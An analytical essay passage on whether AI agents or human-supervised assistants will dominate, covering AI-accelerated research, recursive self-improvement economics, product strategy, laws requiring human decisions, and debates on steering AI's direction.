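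Claude's share of the work rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but Amdahl's law limits how much this can speed up the whole. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. These estimates are rough, because 26% of the work may not take 26% of the time, and researchers also use AI for the other 74%. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of its progress.

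In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for work that agents can't yet do. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if for the conference.

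Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and had reviewed the literature, repaired broken servers and run hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents lacked judgment about what was worth doing. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but chose a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of tests too small to show whether the ideas would work, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims and kept the weak designs.

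As in the bridge example, the agents supplied plenty of calculations, but the weak link still limited the result, and the papers were close to worthless. A researcher who chose the direction and used the same system as an assistant could have kept the benefit of all its engineering. On questions like these, that researcher would still gain more from better engineering than someone who handed over the whole project.

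Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. The researchers had to step in three times, to fix a software fault, grant an extra day and ask for clearer writing. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the choice of model was probably not the main problem, but developers have released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score, which agents do well.

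Other evidence suggests that judgment is improving too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, choosing between possible next steps is a much narrower task than choosing what to study for six days.

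Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, ask under what conditions AI progress would speed itself up with no further growth in staff or computing. Better AI makes researchers more productive, they find better algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- The return to research. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, while research staff and research computing roughly triple. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set this number at 1.
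- The response of AI ability to better algorithms. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and estimate this number at 6.5. In practice, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- The response of research to AI ability, which nobody has measured well.

Each additional point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive to lead to improvements worth roughly another point, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

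Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity rises about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is 9% per point over 16 points. They would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

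The conclusion that AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration could easily change, though. The economists cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising as models improve.

The condition doesn't depend on whether agents or assistants make researchers more productive. The fourfold figure came from people who work with Claude, and if assistance raised their productivity fast enough, AI progress would accelerate without full autonomy. The difference between agents and assistants would appear later, when human researchers became the scarce input. Cunningham and colleagues list researchers' limited time as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with computing for experiments and high-quality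 data.

Agents may also improve only some parts of the process. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect agents to be good at finding better prompts and better software around a model, since they can test many ideas cheaply. The main training run on large amounts of text is harder to improve, because learning whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of time and money. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that end when there is little left to improve in the easy part.

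They also think AI may improve quickly at easily checked tasks without improving as much at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Agents could then take over AI research without the growth that Sytsma calculated for Agent World.

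## What the argument means for efforts to favour assistance

People who would rather see AI assist than act alone could work on building better assistants. This is an example of differential development, which means deliberately speeding up some uses of a technology relative to others. The strategy looks futile if agents gain more than assistants from every improvement in the models they share, because the next model will help agents more whatever the builders of assistants achieve.

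Only part of a product's yearly gain comes from the models. The rest comes from product work, such as a clearer display, a better search tool or links from each figure to its source. The argument about human time applies only to the gain from models, so it leaves open how much product work can add.

If better models alone raise the value of assistance by 10% a year and the value of autonomy by 40% a year, product work has to raise the value of assistance by about another 27% a year (1.40/1.10 − 1) to keep the ratio between them constant.

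| Product work adds to assistance each year | Total yearly growth of assistance | Assistance relative to autonomy after five years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.48 |
| 27.3% | 40% | 1.00 |
| 35% | 48.5% | 1.34 |

These growth rates are invented, but 27% a year would be a lot for any product. Over five years, it would make assistance 3.3 times as valuable as better models alone would. An extra 10% a year would still leave the ratio of assistance's value to agents' value 61% higher after five years than it would otherwise have been, and the ratio would take 4.8 years to halve instead of 2.9. A given percentage gain for assistance raises the ratio by the same percentage however fast agents are growing. So if agents gain more from each model, builders of assistants need to do more work to keep up, but their work is still useful.

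The 27% is too low if the makers of agents also improve their products. If their product work adds 20% a year, product work on assistance must add 53%. Product gains may also not last. A feature that catches a model's arithmetic mistakes becomes useless once the model stops making them, and its builders have to find another improvement to get back to where they were.

If models improve more slowly, product work has to add less to assistance to keep its ratio to autonomy constant. For example, if models added only 5% to assistance and 20% to autonomy each year, product work would need to add 14% to assistance. Someone who wants to favour assistance therefore has a reason to care about the overall pace of AI, even though assistants would also improve more slowly if that pace fell.

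### Where 27% a year could come from

If human time limits assistance, the obvious way to get more from it is to spend less human time on each decision. A person gets 27% more done when each task takes 21% less of their time. To gain that much every year, the consultant who spends 15 minutes on each memo would have to spend under 12 next year and under 6 after four years. In the fifth year she would have four and a half minutes, less than the five she needed to decide what she was willing to put her name to. Savings on this scale can hold the ratio steady for a few years, but not indefinitely.

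*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes a search tool that may have saved US patent examiners a lot of time. Examiners have to find earlier inventions that resemble the one in an application, and could spend a whole day sifting through thousands of documents. In 2021 the patent office began adding AI search to their software. An examiner can now mark a relevant document and get more like it in seconds, which took hours with the old system. By June 2024, almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the AI search features. This shows that they found the tools worth trying, but it doesn't show whether they grant better patents as a result.

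Some product gains need no new model. Couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into a building, which is hard for those with impaired hearing. In 2024, developers at one delivery platform added a chatbot that turns the courier's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. According to research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, couriers with impaired hearing had been getting more bad reviews than others with similar experience. The chatbot closed that gap, and they then did better than their colleagues. But gains like this come from removing a particular obstacle, which developers can do only once.

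Helping people recognise good advice might be worth more. If grades measured value, people with the strongest models in Merali's trial would have gained 16% to 40% by recognising that the models' work was better than their own and leaving it unchanged. That is about as much as eight to 17 months of the required growth. They would also gain more from every later model, because their work would improve along with the model's, and this would raise the 10% itself. Nobody has yet shown how to teach people to recognise good advice on work they find hard to judge, or how to build a product that helps them do it.

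On tasks with little room for improvement, the assistant may have to take almost as little of the person's time as the agent does. With the better model, the booking agent left the family $34 per trip and the assistant $29.50. Cutting the person's time with the assistant from 20 minutes to under 11 would make it the better choice again. But if the agent then stopped making mistakes, it would leave $37, and even a flawless assistant could beat that only by taking less than six minutes of the person's time, compared with the agent's four.

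### When agents benefit from the same work

People who build agents can also use much of this work. The patent office's search tool could return documents to an agent as easily as to an examiner. Software that remembers a user's preferences shortens the instructions the user gives to either an assistant or an agent. Automatic checks that help a person spot a bad draft also let an agent reject its own bad drafts and try again. But a display that puts each figure next to its source mainly helps the person who has to read it.

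Suppose agents get a share s of whatever percentage gain the product work brings to assistance. The yearly gain p that holds the ratio must then satisfy 1.10 × (1 + p) = 1.40 × (1 + s × p), which gives

p = 0.30 / (1.10 − 1.40 × s)

| Share of the gain that agents also get | Product gain needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 600% |
| 79% or more | No gain is large enough |

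So the choice of improvements to work on matters at least as much as the amount of effort. For example, better automatic checking may be the most valuable improvement to an assistant and still shift the balance towards agents.

### Work that needs a human decision

The ratio example assumed that assistance keeps growing, but people can stop using it entirely for a particular task, as the family did when it switched to the agent. People are least likely to abandon assistance in work that benefits from human involvement.

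Learning is the clearest case, because a student whose essay is written by an agent learns nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a tool that would give aircraft mechanics realistic faults to diagnose, much as a flight simulator trains pilots. A better model can pick better exercises, but the mechanic still has to do them. However, fewer people would train as mechanics if agents and robots maintained the aircraft, while people who learn Italian for pleasure might carry on.

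Part of the value of a personal choice lies in the act of choosing. An agent can predict which restaurant somebody would like, and most people would accept a good guess. But few would let an agent name their child, even if it could perfectly predict the name they would choose.

Costly errors that are hard to detect are a weaker case, because the person stays there for lack of evidence about the agent. Suppose a correct contract is worth $100, an attempt costs $5, and a faulty clause costs $1 million when it fails in court years later. By the earlier formula, an agent breaks even if it gets about one contract in 10,500 wrong. Showing that its error rate is below that takes more than 31,000 contracts in a row without a fault, and the firm will have replaced the model several times before the faults come to light. Until such evidence exists, a careful firm keeps a lawyer. But the lawyer may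 be no better at finding the faulty clause, and nobody has tested 31,000 of the lawyer's contracts either.

### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Lawmakers can also require a human decision, however capable the models are. On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law known as the No Robo Bosses Act. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker from 1 July 2027. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person has to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the system's output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. These rules are narrower than the ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone that CBS News described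 in *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

The bill's author said in a release from Sen. McNerney's office that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". How far the law achieves this depends on the reviewers. The law doesn't define "primarily", and because a reviewer may look at the same data as the system, a hurried one could confirm nearly everything. The law also covers only some of the decisions managers make. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, would also have applied to hiring, promotions and job assignments.

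Newsom signed other laws of this kind at the same time. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports, though AI may still advise. Another prevents lawyers from handing core legal work such as drafting briefs entirely to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. A person has to confirm a dismissal that software recommends, but none of this stops an employer from giving a worker's whole job to an agent. From 1 January 2027, an employer that does so on a large scale only has to state in the layoff notice which jobs it is automating and with what technology.

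The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of decision but requires less human involvement. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains. It doesn't require a person to approve each case, so a system that decides thousands of loan applications under one supervisor who can step in might comply.

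The duty has not taken effect yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used for tasks such as screening job applicants and scoring credit. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, an amendment that entered into force six days before that date delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Laws can therefore keep a human decision in place for as long as lawmakers want it, but they may not want it for long if competitors elsewhere do without one.

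### Whether the direction of AI can be chosen

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call the choice between agents and tools a "false choice". They argue that agents will come because agents are far more useful, and that people can only decide whether to speed up their arrival. The three founded Mechanize, which promised in its launch statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, to supply training data and simulated workplaces for "the full automation of the economy". They stand to profit if they are right, but their argument still deserves an answer.

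Barnett and colleagues conclude from the history of invention that technologies appear soon after they become possible, whoever invents them. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for the telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, separated for more than 10,000 years, both had irrigation, cities on a grid and professional armies.

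On their account, societies give up a technology only if they have a good substitute. The United States could manage with little nuclear power because it had coal and gas, but many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Human cloning is not a real exception, because it would take decades to bring any advantage, whereas agents would bring one at once. A person has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms, so a country without such machines would soon fall behind.

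The history mainly supports the claim that somebody will build capable agents. It is much weaker evidence about what share of the work agents will do in 2030, which differential development tries to change. The examples also include only technologies that people pursued, since an invention that everyone neglected has no rival inventors to count. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and a ten-year delay would be a success for somebody who wants time to make assistants better and agents safer. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied to them in *Technocalvinism* that differential development is achievable and that total determinism is wrong.

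Acemoglu and colleagues dispute that the market picks the most useful technology. Suppose a firm's product earns $100 and its skilled workers, who are hard to replace, get $40 of it. Automation would cut earnings to $80 and the workers' share to $5. The owners' share would rise from $60 to $75, so they automate even though the firm produces less. They cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn such premiums. They also blame AI companies' habit of selling automation and the field's fixation on machines that outperform people at everything. Their remedies include government investment in AI for health care and education, changes to the tax code and more say for workers.

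Barnett and colleagues would answer that no subsidy can keep an assistant in use once an agent does the same job for a fraction of the price. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon. They argue that an automatic system has to be almost flawless to be useful, while a tool that helps an expert does not, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. The break-even calculation supports this argument much more where errors are expensive than where they are cheap. The advantage they see for assistants also shrinks as models make fewer mistakes, so it can't be the whole case for steering AI towards assistance.

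Favouring assistants would not always achieve what they want, either. They count a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable. One of their imaginary tools guides an untrained person through aircraft repairs step by step. That person reads the output and acts on it, so the tool is an assistant, but it makes a mechanic's training worthless. They also describe two real apps, one that coaches cleaners and one through which Amazon directs delivery drivers, and guess that both use much the same technology. They admit they can't predict which design will prevail. The economist Joshua Gans has criticised their proposal, and AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that technology's effects on jobs come from millions of business decisions that no planner can foresee.

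The physicist Max Tegmark would ban the most powerful systems instead of subsidising the alternatives. In a speech in Lisbon in November 2024, he called for "tool AI" and described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at virtually all tasks, as "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", as Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay with similar proposals, would still allow narrow systems, passive ones that answer questions, and general ones up to human level. Many ordinary agents would fit within those limits. Such a ban would remove the most autonomous systems but would not change the competition between booking agents and booking assistants.

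Both sides cite nuclear weapons as evidence. Barnett and colleagues stress that many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, counts non-proliferation as a success so far, though he doesn't expect such restraint to last for ever. He agrees with Mechanize that standing still is unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He concludes that people should choose what to accelerate, and favours technologies that defend people and spread power.

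For AI, that means building tools rather than highly autonomous agents now, and later connecting people to them more closely, for example through brain–computer interfaces. This directly challenges the premise that human time stays fixed. Closer connections might well reduce the time spent reading and giving instructions, but it is less clear that they would help the consultant decide what to sign.

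Buterin's other proposal, legal liability for the people who use AI, needs no new devices. The firm in the earlier example skipped its review because customers bore most of the cost of its mistakes. If they could recover their losses, the firm would save money by checking. Liability would thus restrain agents only where they do harm. It works badly against users who can't pay, so Buterin would extend it to the companies that develop and deploy AI. He concedes that it doesn't work on armies.

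The objection he takes most seriously is that all this is too slow. If AI matches people within three years and far surpasses them three years later, improving the good uses won't be enough. If liability proves too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Such a cut would probably hit agents harder than assistants, since agents use far more computing per task. To make it possible, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed their approval every week. One approval would cover every chip, so no signatory could keep only its own machines running. The scheme would not restrain a country that makes its own chips without the lock.
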